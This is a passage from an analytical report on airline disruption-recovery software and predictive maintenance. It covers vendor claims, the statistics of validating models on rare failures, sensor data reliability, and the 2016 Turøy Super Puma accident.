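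Cost settings also affect how much people have to check. De Bruin and colleagues added a penalty for each changed assignment and found that it greatly reduced the number of changes, at a higher cost. They wanted to keep the schedule stable, but a dispatcher or crew controller also has to recheck each change. A manager who lowers the penalty to save money therefore gives those people more to check at the busiest time.

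An airline could assure the solver's safety without proving that it always finds the cheapest plan. It could plant errors in test data, such as an expired deferral or a crew ten minutes over its limit, and confirm that the solver rejects every plan that depends on them. It could also stop the solver from issuing plans when its maintenance data are more than a few minutes old.

A separate checking program would go further by reading the technical log and crew records directly and testing each final plan against the rules. Checking a finished plan is much simpler than finding a good one, so the airline could assure the checker thoroughly and let the supplier keep improving the optimiser. This answers much of the worry about delaying better products. The checker would not catch an unrecorded deferral or a condition left out of the log.

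### Relieving overloaded controllers

Supporters of fuller automation point to the limits of human controllers. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that controllers cannot assess all the effects of a large disruption by hand, and that time pressure leads them to favour the first feasible plan they find. The researchers' solver is intended partly for situations in which manual recovery is "infeasible". SITA, an industry-owned air transport technology company, makes a similar point in a statement published by ATC Network as *New acquisition brings proven AI disruption recovery to airlines worldwide*, which describes controllers making fast decisions in a system that is already stretched.

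Both argue mainly from cost and speed, but the argument also applies to safety. A controller making 40 changes may forget the deferral on the last aircraft, while a program applies the same rules to every aircraft. The breakdowns at Southwest in 2022 and Delta in 2024 make the worry about overload hard to dismiss.

A controller may know things that are missing from the data, such as that the mechanic in Faro has gone home ill, or that an engineer mentioned a valve that morning. Full automation would lose that knowledge. A solver that produces a new plan every 16 seconds could also issue changes faster than dispatchers and crews can check them, which would shift the overload to them.

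There is little direct evidence on whether automation reduces errors. Rodrigues and colleagues report lower recovery costs than with manual methods, but that does not mean fewer errors. In KLM's tests, the full solver found a feasible plan for every case, while the simple program found one for only 64 per cent of the delay cases and 43 per cent of the cases with missing aircraft or crews. Experienced controllers might well have done better than the simple program.

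An airline could settle more of this question by replaying past disruptions. Controllers and the solver would separately plan the recovery for the same day from the same information. Engineers and crew planners would then count the duty breaches, missed repairs and broken deferral conditions in each plan before dispatchers correct anything, because the corrections would hide the difference between the plans.

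### What suppliers and airlines now claim and plan

A GE Aerospace data scientist told a conference in July 2026 that three major US airlines use the company's recovery solver, according to CAPA's *Major US airlines use our network recovery solver software*. He said the solver can take in "everything", including crew, flight and hotel data. The outcome in the Faro example would depend on whether "everything" includes open deferrals, with their deadlines and conditions.

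SITA bought Big Blue Analytics, a Barcelona company, in June 2026. Its product, OCC Assistant Manager (OCCam), plans aircraft, crews, passengers and maintenance together and gives controllers a ranked list of feasible plans. Airlines have used it in live operations for about six years, according to NewsGhana's *SITA Buys Big Blue Analytics To Cut Airline Disruption*. Military Aerospace's *SITA acquires Big Blue Analytics to expand airline disruption recovery capabilities* adds that OCCam records decisions and their outcomes. These records would be useful for assurance if they also showed which plans controllers rejected as unsafe or illegal.

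SITA claims that OCCam has cut disruption costs by up to 30 per cent. It estimates that an airline with just over 100 aircraft spends $70–80 million a year on disruption and could save $20–30 million by cutting that by 25 to 30 per cent. Those percentages give savings of $17.5–24 million. The release includes no comparison with similar airlines that lack the product.

Airlines' own claims are also hard to interpret. British Airways' chief executive credits technology, including AI, for record punctuality at Heathrow, where 86 per cent of flights left on time in the first quarter of 2025. But PYMNTS's *AI Helped British Airways Reach Its Best On-Time Performance* (2026) also reports 600 extra staff there, so the software's contribution is unclear. KLM's vice-president for operations and decision support calls the new solver "a possible game-changer", which suggests that in 2025 the airline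 still expected most of the benefit to come.

The next step is software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. SITA plans to use language models and groups of agents to predict disruption earlier and automate parts of recovery, according to Travolution's *SITA acquires Big Blue Analytics to manage airline disruption*. Amadeus, which supplies airline booking systems, has tested an agent that rebooks passengers by telephone, and considers it ready for use. Travel Daily Media's *Amadeus report reveals AI opportunities for airlines* also mentions agents that monitor the work on an aircraft between flights, which Icelandair and Southwest have explored.

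These agents carry very different risks. An agent that books a passenger onto the wrong flight causes annoyance and expense, but one that swaps aircraft could send aircraft A to Faro before a controller has looked at the plan. On EASA's scale, a solver that ranks plans for a controller would be at Level 1B, and an agent that made swaps under supervision at Level 2B.

An airline could start by automating low-risk swaps. It might let an agent exchange two aircraft of the same type if neither has an open deferral and both crews stay at least an hour inside their duty limits. Every other swap would go to a controller. Even this rule depends on the agent having a complete and current list of deferrals.

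Connecting those records may take years. In October 2026 SITA agreed to pay $500 million for Flightscape, whose planning and operations software more than 90 airlines use. SITA wants an airline's staff and partners to have the same information when plans change. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. Biometric Update's *SITA pursues one-stop aviation technology model with latest acquisition* reports that SITA will then connect the products in stages but has given no detailed schedule.

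## Whether a model can be validated against failures that rarely happen

A developer can test a recovery solver on any number of invented disruptions, but testing a predictive maintenance model requires records of part failures, which are scarce. Much of the disagreement about maintenance credit is therefore over how much a few failures can prove.

### How many failures a test needs

Suppose an airline's anti-ice valves have failed k times and the model gave an alert in time on every occasion. Call the chance that it detects any one failure d. If the failures are independent of each other, the chance of detecting all k is dᵏ. A poor model could manage this by luck, so statisticians conventionally reject any value of d that would produce such a good record less than 5 per cent of the time. The lowest value left is the 95 per cent lower bound:

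dᵏ = 0.05, so d = 0.05^(1/k)

| Failures, all detected | 95% lower bound on detection |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A model that misses one failing valve in four would still catch ten out of ten about one time in 18. Supporting a claim that a model catches 90 per cent of failures takes 29 failures if it misses none, and 46 if it misses one. The oil debris sensor that had to catch about 98.5 per cent of failing bearings would need to catch nearly 200 without a miss.

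The time this takes depends on how often the part fails. In a fleet of 100 aircraft, each with two valves and flying 3,500 hours a year, a valve type that fails once in 20,000 hours produces 35 failures a year, so the fleet reaches 59 in about 20 months. If the valve fails once in a million hours, like the backup valve in the certification example, reaching 59 failures takes 84 years. Models are thus easiest to validate on parts that fail often. Those failures mostly cost money rather than endanger the aircraft, because designers have made dangerous failures rare.

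The bound also assumes that the model stays the same. When a supplier retrains it, engineers can test the new version on the old failures, but the result proves little if the supplier used those failures in the retraining.

### The arguments of 1993

A similar calculation applies to a system that should never fail. If it fails at a constant rate p per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−pT). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/p. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours therefore requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft fly in under a year. Supporting a claim of one in a billion requires three billion hours, or about 286 years of flying by a fleet of 3,000 airliners.

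In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish that software was reliable enough for life-critical use. They calculated that if software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years for the first failure. They also considered fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

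Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine prior belief with evidence. For an observer with no prior belief, the chance that a system will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 0.1 per cent chance of running another million. Anyone who concludes from that test that the system will run a million hours without failing must have more or less believed it beforehand.

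A good development process can justify only part of that belief. If all that is known about a method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even if all 22 models that easyJet was using in 2025 had met their targets, the next one would have a 23/24 chance of doing so, or about 96 per cent. Learning assurance can therefore prove only a limited amount without results from service.

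Butler and Finelli did find an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion level takes about 16 months. They pointed out that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct. A predictive maintenance model looks like such a system, because it processes one flight at a time and a computer can replay years of flights quickly. For the valve, checking the model's answers means knowing which recorded flights came shortly before a failure.

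In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and its answer key now mattered more. They also said others had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Predictive maintenance is a promising candidate for this because the model need not be nearly as reliable as the aircraft.

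### Why the model can miss one fault in ten

Suppose a fault arises once in 100,000 flight hours. It causes a catastrophe only if the model misses it and the backup is also out of action, which is the case one time in 1,000. If the model misses one fault in ten, the rate of catastrophes per flight hour is

10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

This meets the certification target for a catastrophic failure, and a record of 29 failures with none missed would support the model's share of it. Littlewood and Strigini favour designs of this kind, in which no single piece of software has to be ultra-reliable. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that forbid engineers to assume safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, likewise advise against designs whose reliability depends on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

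Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the model's misses have nothing to do with the state of the backup. Suppose 1 per cent of the faults come from dust in the air ducts. Dust confuses the model, which misses 60 per cent of these faults, and it also clogs the backup, which is out of action 5 per cent of the time. The overall averages can still be one in ten and one in 1,000. But the dust cases alone now contribute

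10⁻⁵ × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 3 × 10⁻⁹

which is three times the target. The test record would probably not reveal this, because there is a 75 per cent chance that none of the 29 failures involved dust.

Experiments on software give good reason to doubt that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Similarly, a mechanic may be more likely to miss a fault that the model has missed.

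### When most alerts are false

A model that gave an alert after every flight would detect every failure, so a test also has to count false alerts. Consider an airline with 800 flights a day, or 292,000 a year, of which 200 carry a warning sign of valve failure. A model that detects 90 per cent of these gives 180 correct alerts. If it also gives a false alert on 0.1 per cent of the other 291,800 flights, that adds about 292:

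share of alerts that are correct = 180 ÷ (180 + 292) ≈ 38%

If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, there are about 2,918 false alerts, and the share of alerts that are correct drops to about 6 per cent. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the model is right on 99 per cent of healthy flights. With 22 such models, the airline's engineers would receive about 176 false alerts a day, or about 18 if the false-alarm rate were 0.1 per cent.

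Requiring a high score on three of the last five flights greatly reduces false alerts if the errors are random. If each flight has a 1 per cent chance of a false high score, the chance of three in five flights is about one in 100,000. But the rule does not remove false alerts with a lasting cause, such as a sensor that reads slightly high on every flight.

The 200 flights also provide less evidence than 200 separate failures would. If a failing valve shows signs throughout its last 100 flights, all 200 come from two valves. The model's 180 correct alerts then represent only two detected failures, which support a lower bound of 22 per cent on its detection rate.

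### How maintenance hides the outcome

When an airline acts on an alert, it loses the chance to see whether the alert was right. For example, nobody knows how much longer the suspect fuel valve on easyJet's G-EZAJ would have lasted if the airline had not acted on the alert.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that when a safety monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, this does not prove the braking was necessary. Researchers can simulate what would have happened without braking, but the answer depends on the simulation. Maintenance engineers have better evidence because they can examine the part they removed. Rajamani considers workshop teardown findings the most direct check on a prediction. A torn seal confirms that a valve was deteriorating,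 but it does not show how many more flights the valve would have lasted.

Statisticians call a part's record censored if the part left service before it failed. The part's life was at least as long as the record, so the analyst should count its hours but not a failure. Suppose a fleet's valves fly 400,000 hours in total and five fail, each after 4,000 hours. The failure rate is one per 80,000 hours. An analyst who kept only the failed valves' records would calculate one per 4,000 hours, which is 20 times too high.

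Counting this way works if mechanics removed the other valves for reasons unrelated to their condition, such as a fixed schedule, but it misleads if they removed them because of alerts. Suppose they removed 15 valves after alerts and 12 of these were about to fail. Without the model there would have been 17 failures, or about one per 24,000 hours, so the calculated rate makes the valve look more than three times as reliable as it is. An airline that used that rate to justify a longer inspection interval would be relying on the model without saying so.

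Acting on alerts also changes the data used to train the next version of the model. Suppose the model detects torn valve seals well. Mechanics will replace those valves in time, so torn seals will largely disappear from the failure records. If the supplier labels every flight that was not followed by a failure as healthy, the retrained model will learn to treat the signs of a torn seal as harmless.

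To prevent this, the airline can label removed valves according to what the workshop finds. For parts whose failure only costs money, it could also ignore a few alerts chosen at random and see which of those parts fail.

### How wrong an estimate of remaining life can be

A remaining useful life estimate is a stronger claim than an alert because it predicts when the part will fail. Suppose a model predicts that a valve will last 60 more flights, and its past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 flights. The valve then has a 5 per cent chance of failing within about 35 flights (60 − 1.64 × 15) and a 0.1 per cent chance within about 14 (60 − 3.09 × 15). An airline worried only about cost might plan the replacement for flight 35, but it would want to act by flight 14 if the failure were dangerous.

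The same arithmetic applies to checking these limits. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of valves fail before their limit, 59 valves must all outlast it. For 0.1 per cent, about 3,000 must. The bell curve can support the same claim with fewer valves only if extreme errors follow the same pattern as ordinary ones. That assumption is weakest for a kind of failure that was not in the model's training data.

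A model's average error can hide the errors that matter for safety. Suppose one model always predicts a valve's failure 20 flights too early, and another predicts it 20 flights too early half the time and 20 too late the other half. Both have an average absolute error of 20 flights, but only the second could leave a valve on the aircraft until it fails. If an airline replaces every valve at the lower limit of its predicted life, it learns whether that limit was safe but not whether the estimate was accurate, so a model that always predicted far too short a life would seem perfect.

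Developers sometimes measure uncertainty by training several versions of a model and comparing their estimates. Disagreement is a useful warning, but versions trained on the same data may agree and still be wrong about a failure that the data don't include.

### Simulated engines, test rigs and injected faults

Few real parts run to failure, so researchers often use simulated ones. The best-known examples are C-MAPSS and its successor N-CMAPSS, NASA data sets in which simulated jet engines degrade until they fail. Because each engine's full life is known, researchers can check an estimate of its remaining life at any point. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, describe the data sets as standard benchmarks for remaining useful life but argue that simulated wear cannot fully reflect the variety of airline operations.

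*Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, compares a neural network designed for sequences with simpler methods, then tests the network on FD004, simulated engine data from C-MAPSS that covers six flight regimes and two fault modes. The study concludes that the resulting maintenance protocol detects failures reliably and keeps the fleet ready. Simulated engines are a fair way to compare methods, but they cannot support a conclusion about a real fleet, whose engines can fail in more than two ways.

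Other substitutes for rare failures use aircraft parts, recordings of real flights or physics-based models. On a test rig, engineers can wear out real valves and record when each one fails. If they speed up the wear with extra heat and vibration, though, the valves may fail differently from those that spend years in dust and salt air. Engineers can also add artificial faults to flight recordings. Lin and colleagues describe CAFUC2, a data set in which researchers did this for four types of light aircraft, pairing normal samples with faulty ones. A tester could vary the size of the fault to find the smallest one that a model detects. With a physics-based model, an engineer can similarly calculate how much more slowly a valve opens as friction increases.

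All these methods require someone to think of the fault first. Littlewood and Strigini suggest allowing for this by estimating how often an assumption holds and counting the system as failing whenever it does not. Suppose the model detects 95 per cent of torn seals and sticking valves in rig tests, and these two causes account for 92 per cent of the valve failures in workshop records. The model's overall detection rate is then at least 0.95 × 0.92, or about 87 per cent. Raising its rig score to 99 per cent would lift this minimum only to 91 per cent, because the other causes remain untested.

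### A test on real airline flights

Pneuma, a benchmark published in October 2026 by Lin and colleagues from China Southern Airlines and two Beijing universities, uses data on the bleed air system from 71,451 flights. The flights were recorded between December 2021 and June 2026 on the Airbus A320 and A321 and the Boeing 777 and 787. The bleed air system supplies compressed air from the engines to other systems. The data cover nine combinations of aircraft type and fault, such as a faulty high-pressure valve on the A320, and every fault appears in the maintenance logs.

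The researchers label the last 100 flights before each fault as warnings, and label flights as normal only if they were more than 500 flights before a fault or more than 50 after one. This keeps the two groups clearly apart, but a model in service must also classify the 400 flights in between, which the benchmark leaves out. If an airline replaced a worn valve before anyone logged a fault, the valve's last flights could be labelled normal.

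Lin and colleagues tested more than 25 models and found that even strong recent ones "struggle with subtle fault signatures". Models did better when they received more examples and when they analysed several sensor readings together. Models that forecast normal behaviour well also tended to spot anomalies well.

The benchmark's anomaly-detection task tests models on failure modes absent from training, because they train only on normal flights and then have to pick out the faulty ones. However, the researchers chose the sensors and phases of flight with bleed air faults in mind, so an unforeseen fault might not show up in that data. A harder test would be to train a model on four of the five A320 fault scenarios and test it on the fifth.

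The number of flights again overstates the evidence. The A320 high-pressure valve dataset has 8,681 flights. If a tenth of them were warnings, with 100 warnings per fault, they would come from about nine faults, and detecting all nine would support a lower bound of 72 per cent on the detection rate. A fair test must also keep all the flights before a given fault together, in either the training set or the test set. Two flights in the same week with the same failing valve produce similar data, so a model trained on one would easily classify the other correctly.

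### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

An assessor who can justify some prior belief, for example with rig tests or experience from other fleets, needs to observe fewer failures. But an optimistic prior could justify almost any conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger by having the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculate the worst result consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops this method further.

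Suppose the evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence that a model misses no more than 5 per cent of failures, and the airline wants to claim that it misses no more than 10 per cent. In the worst case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the miss rate is exactly 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is just over 10. After k failures, all detected, confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.95ᵏ ÷ (0.9 × 0.95ᵏ + 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ)

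This reaches 95 per cent after 14 failures, about half the 29 needed without a prior, although the two kinds of confidence are not strictly the same.

Under this method, one missed failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero if a good model might never miss a failure, as far as the assessor knows. If there is evidence that even a good model misses at least 1 per cent of failures, a miss on the fifteenth failure reduces the worst-case confidence to 77 per cent.

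Salako and Muhammad found a similar collapse in their study of self-driving cars. They considered an assessor who knows whether each error was a missed danger or a false alarm but can justify only a minimum for the total error rate. After a single error, the assessor's confidence drops to zero, and later successes never restore it. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a separate minimum rate for each kind of error. They also warn that records which do not distinguish the two kinds can make even a cautious assessor too optimistic. An airline should therefore log missed failures and false alarms separately, because four errors could be four needless inspections or four failures in flight.

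Airlines could also pool their failure records, but evidence from one airline only partly applies to another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car is safer in a second city. The car must still drive another 69 million miles before the assessor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it is 100 times safer there than human drivers.

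A later study, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), finds that evidence from an old setting helps, but only up to a limit. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence from 84.4 to about 89.9 per cent, and more from the old setting would add little.

For pooled valve records, another airline's routes or a redesigned part is the closest equivalent to a second city. Failures recorded before the supplier modified the 737 MAX valve are weak evidence about the modified version, even if many airlines contribute records.

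### Earning a longer interval step by step

When failures are scarce, supporters of maintenance credit can ask for less credit at first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing a new system gradually, so that the risk stays acceptable while safe operation provides evidence for wider use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how to update the estimated reliability of a safety barrier with results from operation and recalculate the risk to the whole system.

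The oil debris sensor shows what such stages could look like. As before, a bearing fails 300 hours after the first visible debris and each inspection misses one failing bearing in five. The last two columns give what the sensor must achieve to keep the total share of missed bearings at 0.8 per cent:

| Hours between inspections | Failing bearings that inspections alone miss | Detection the sensor needs | Failures in a row it must catch to show this |
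|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | None | 0 |
| 200 | 12% | 93.3% | 44 |
| 300 | 20% | 96% | 74 |
| 500 | 52% | 98.5% | 194 |

The first extension, to 200 hours, requires evidence from less than a quarter as many failures as the full change to 500 hours. While mechanics still inspect every 100 hours, they also find failing bearings that the sensor missed, which provides the evidence for the next extension. Each extension makes that evidence scarcer, and an airline could eventually have to wait many years for enough failures.

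An airline could also seek credit only for torn seals, which engineers understand and can reproduce on a rig, and keep an inspection for everything else. MSG-3 already allows similar hybrid tasks for failures that do not affect safety. This approach requires examples of only one kind of failure, but the workshop has to identify the cause of each failure correctly.

The possibility that a validation is wrong supports those who would keep the full inspection and use predictions only as advice. In an example from Strigini (2025), 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in ten million per flight, and the other 10 per cent have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given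 Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which an assessment before service was badly wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the valve model. Suppose it missed 5 per cent of failures in validation, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the validation is wrong and the model misses all of them. The overall chance of a miss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 14.5 per cent. If mechanics keep an inspection that independently finds 80 per cent of failing valves, the chance that both the model and the inspection miss a failure is 2.9 per cent.

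The anti-ice valve fails 35 times a year across the fleet, so an airline could reduce the 10 per cent doubt within a few years and then ask for a longer interval. The airline would have to wait 84 years for 59 failures of the backup valve, so that inspection has to remain in place unless engineers can justify a change without relying on the model's record.

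## Whether sensor data can bear the weight of the decision

A predictive maintenance model estimates a part's condition from sensor data alone. Even a model validated on hundreds of failures will mislead engineers if that data is wrong. A sensor may give a false reading, readings may arrive late or not at all, or the part may fail in a way that doesn't affect anything the sensors measure. An airline needs a different defence against each of these problems.

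### From the valve to the model

A sensor on the anti-ice valve converts the valve's position into a voltage. A unit on the aircraft samples that voltage at intervals, converts each sample to a number and adds a timestamp. Software on the ground then converts the numbers into seconds, pounds per square inch and degrees, works out how long the valve took to open, and matches the result to a particular valve by its serial number. The model calculates a score after these steps.

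Later processing cannot remove the errors that slow sampling introduces. If the unit samples the valve's position once a second, the measured opening time can be wrong by almost a second either way. The usual scatter in the earlier example was 0.3 seconds, so the sampling error alone could give a healthy valve a score of 3. Slow sampling also creates false vibration signals. A vibration of 90 cycles a second, sampled 100 times a second, looks exactly like one of 10 cycles a second. An airline that buys a model often has to work with a sampling rate the manufacturer chose years earlier for another purpose.

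Clock errors can also make sensor data misleading. On one helicopter, investigators found that the clock on the monitoring system's memory card was about 11 minutes fast. An airliner can climb 20,000 feet in that time, and the outside air may cool by 40°C. If software combined valve readings from one unit with temperatures from another whose clock was that far off, the model would match each valve reading with a temperature from the wrong time.

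| Step | What can go wrong | Would the model's output reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The reading drifts slowly | Seldom, because drift looks like wear or hides it |
| Sampling and recording | Too few samples, or a wrong clock | Only if the scores become visibly erratic |
| Transmission | A flight's data are late or lost | Yes, unless software fills the gap with old values |
| Ground processing | Wrong units or a changed formula | Yes for a large error, seldom for a small one |
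| Matching to a part | Software credits the readings to another valve | Sometimes, as a sudden jump in the score |

### When a sensor gives a wrong reading

A broken sensor that reads zero is easy to catch, but one that drifts by a hundredth of a second per flight is much harder to catch because a valve can slow down at the same rate. Drift in the other direction is more dangerous because it can cancel the signs of a failing valve and keep the valve's score low.

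The usual defence against a faulty sensor is a second measurement. An airline could compare the position sensor's reading with the air pressure beyond the valve, which should rise when the valve opens. If the sensor indicates a slow valve but the pressure rises on time, the engineer should suspect the sensor.

The smallest error this comparison can catch depends on the less precise measurement. Suppose opening times estimated from pressure have a scatter of 0.5 seconds, against 0.3 for the position sensor. Their difference then has a scatter of √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.58 seconds. If engineers investigate only differences of more than three times that, a sensor error of up to 1.7 seconds can pass on a single flight. Averaging 25 flights lowers the limit to about 0.35 seconds, provided the errors vary independently from flight to flight. The airline can therefore catch a sudden fault at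 once only if it is large, and needs weeks to confirm a small one.

A learned model can do this kind of cross-checking with dozens of readings. But if a sensor already read slightly high in the training data, the model will have learned the error as normal. Developers can test how much a bad sensor matters by running the model on recorded flights with one input at a time drifting, frozen or missing, and checking which errors turn an alert into a healthy score.

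### When readings are missing or late

Missing data are easier to manage than false data, as long as the software does not count a missing reading as normal. Suppose the airline issues an alert when a valve scores above 3 on at least three of its last five flights, and a failing valve scores that high on 80 per cent of flights. With data from all five flights, the chance of an alert is 94 per cent. If two flights are missing and the software counts them as normal, all three remaining flights have to score high, so the chance falls to 51 per cent, and the display would not show that any data were missing.

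A data-quality gate is a simple program that checks, before the model runs, that each reading is recent, physically possible and not frozen at one value. If a reading fails, the output should be "no result". The FAA wants an airline's procedures to explain who gets an alert when part of the data chain is missing, as well as when a reading crosses its limit. It also accepts that a system may fill gaps later from data stored on the aircraft. That helps when a radio link fails, but not when somebody had to make a decision before the data arrived.

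The FAA warns that lost data may also affect programmes that combine records from across the fleet to lengthen maintenance intervals. If the base with the dustiest air also has unreliable data downloads, its valves will be underrepresented in the records, and the fleet will look healthier than it is.

When the gate rejects the data, the airline does the manual task instead. This works for tyre pressure, but not if the manual check depends on the same evidence as the sensor, or if nobody can see the fault without taking the machine apart. Both were true of a helicopter gearbox in Norway.

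### The accident at Turøy

On 29 April 2016, an Airbus EC 225 LP Super Puma helicopter, registered LN-OJF, was carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen. It was flying level at 2,000 feet when its main rotor came off, killing all 13 people on board. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in one of eight small planet gears in the main gearbox. The inside of each planet gear forms part of a bearing that rollers run over.

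The helicopter had two kinds of monitoring. Magnetic detectors in the gearbox oil collected metal particles and triggered a cockpit warning if enough particles bridged a small gap. Mechanics inspected these detectors every 50 flight hours. A separate system measured vibration with 25 sensors, eight of them on the main gearbox, but only one covered both stages of planet gears. A full set of measurements took about 20 minutes. After each flight, a ground computer calculated indicators of each component's condition, which engineers at the operator, CHC, compared with thresholds. Airbus Helicopters received the same data.

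The designers had assumed that a damaged bearing surface would shed metal long before the gear broke. This crack started at a microscopic pit, grew beneath the surface and then turned outwards through the gear, shedding very little. The gear released flakes with a total area of about 28 mm² before the final break-up. Tests showed that the detectors caught only 12 per cent of debris from that part of the gearbox, or about 3.4 mm² of the 28 mm². Mechanics had to remove the gearbox once they had collected 50 mm², so the gear would have had to shed over 400 mm², about 15 times as much as it did. A single particle of 2 mm² would also have required removal, but only if it had reached a detector and stayed there.

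CHC's mechanics inspected the detectors six times in the gearbox's last 260 flight hours, most recently about 15 hours before the accident, and found no metal. The investigators later discovered that the oil cooler trapped the larger particles before they could reach the filter, where mechanics might also have found them.

The vibration data gave no warning either. A damaged bearing produces a faint, high-pitched vibration that fades with distance, and the gears around it are louder. Planet gears are especially hard to monitor because they travel around the gearbox as they spin. LN-OJF's gearbox vibrated less than the fleet average. After the accident, Airbus Helicopters reviewed more than 150 flying hours of data and found no trend. The review did not include the last flight because the system never completed that recording session. The memory card did record a chip warning, but only 2.25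 seconds after the engine torque began to change, when the gearbox was already coming apart.

A better algorithm might have extracted more from the same vibration sensor, but the Accident Investigation Board Norway doubted that a technique from NASA research, which can detect faults in planet gear bearings, would have detected this crack. Cranfield University had obtained better results with sensors inside the gearbox, but from limited data and with equipment unsuitable for service. Everything fitted to LN-OJF apparently worked as designed. Even with perfect sensors of the same types and no missing data, the airline could still have received no usable warning.

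### What changed afterwards

Norway and the UK grounded the type within two weeks, except for search and rescue. EASA grounded it in June 2016 and lifted its ban that October, while the Norwegian and UK bans lasted until July 2017. Some of the changes reduced reliance on monitoring. Airbus Helicopters withdrew planet gears with bearings from one of its two suppliers and cut the permitted life of the others from 4,400 flight hours to 1,650, and later to 1,100.

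Other changes were meant to improve detection. Mechanics now had to inspect the detectors every 10 hours instead of every 50. A new magnetic plug, which collects particles before they reach the oil cooler, raised the capture rate from 12 to 50 per cent. According to AIN, EASA made the plug mandatory. The investigators thought these measures reduced the risk, but that the measures could not guarantee mechanics would catch another such crack in time. They also noted that more maintenance tasks create more chances for error.

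Airbus Helicopters estimated that, with the new measures, the chance of an undetected planet gear failure was 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This estimate included experience from an older model with a different gearbox design. When the investigators excluded that model, their estimate was 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, more than six times as high.

The accident also exposed a gap in the rules. EASA's *Rotorcraft chip detection system* acknowledges that helicopters had to have chip detectors, and manufacturers could count them as protection against catastrophic failures, but no explicit rule required anyone to show that they worked. EASA has since introduced one. Commenting on the draft rule, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority questioned whether a system that only just met the proposed criteria would have prevented the accident. Its *Rotorcraft chip detection systems* argues that chip detection is reliable only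 when damage develops slowly and sheds many particles, and cites a principle that there should be at least three opportunities to find damage before a part fails.

Regulators still see a role for monitoring. The FAA (2025) ordered repeated particle inspections on several other Airbus helicopter models with certain planet gear bearings, and EASA has issued guidance on certifying vibration monitoring for airworthiness. But the Accident Investigation Board Norway (2018) warned that it "might not be possible" to design a sufficiently efficient warning system for such parts, and asked the manufacturer to improve the gearbox itself.

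### How far the lesson applies to airliners

A helicopter depends on a single rotor, and many parts of its drive system have no backup, whereas an airliner can fly on one engine and its designers have to show that no single system failure would be catastrophic. The same mistake about an airliner's bleed valve or engine bearing would therefore usually lead to a diversion. Some airliner parts, such as the discs that hold turbine blades, do resemble the planet gear, and airlines retire them after a fixed life whatever their apparent condition.

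Airliners also face the risk that a new kind of failure will not show up in the data. *Engine malfunction involving Airbus Industrie A330-323, 9M-MTM* (2019), a report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, describes a Malaysia Airlines flight from Sydney in January 2018. The left engine exceeded its temperature limit soon after take-off, and the crew reduced thrust. About four hours later, the engine began to bang and vibrate, and the crew landed safely at Alice Springs. A segment of duct inside the engine had broken loose.

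Pratt & Whitney had modified the engine to give more thrust and burn less fuel, and the change made part of the gas path hotter. The heat distorted the duct, which the manufacturer had not seen before in that engine series. The failure occurred 16 times in about four years among 306 modified engines. The airline's trend data for the failed engine showed no rise in temperature or any other reading over the previous 18 months. In two other engines, however, engineers identified the problem after the readings shifted. Trend monitoring was therefore useful, but a flat trend did not show that the duct was sound. Malaysia Airlines introduced scheduled inspections with a borescope, a camera on a thin probe, and Pratt & Whitney redesigned the duct.

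### Whether many sensors make up for one another

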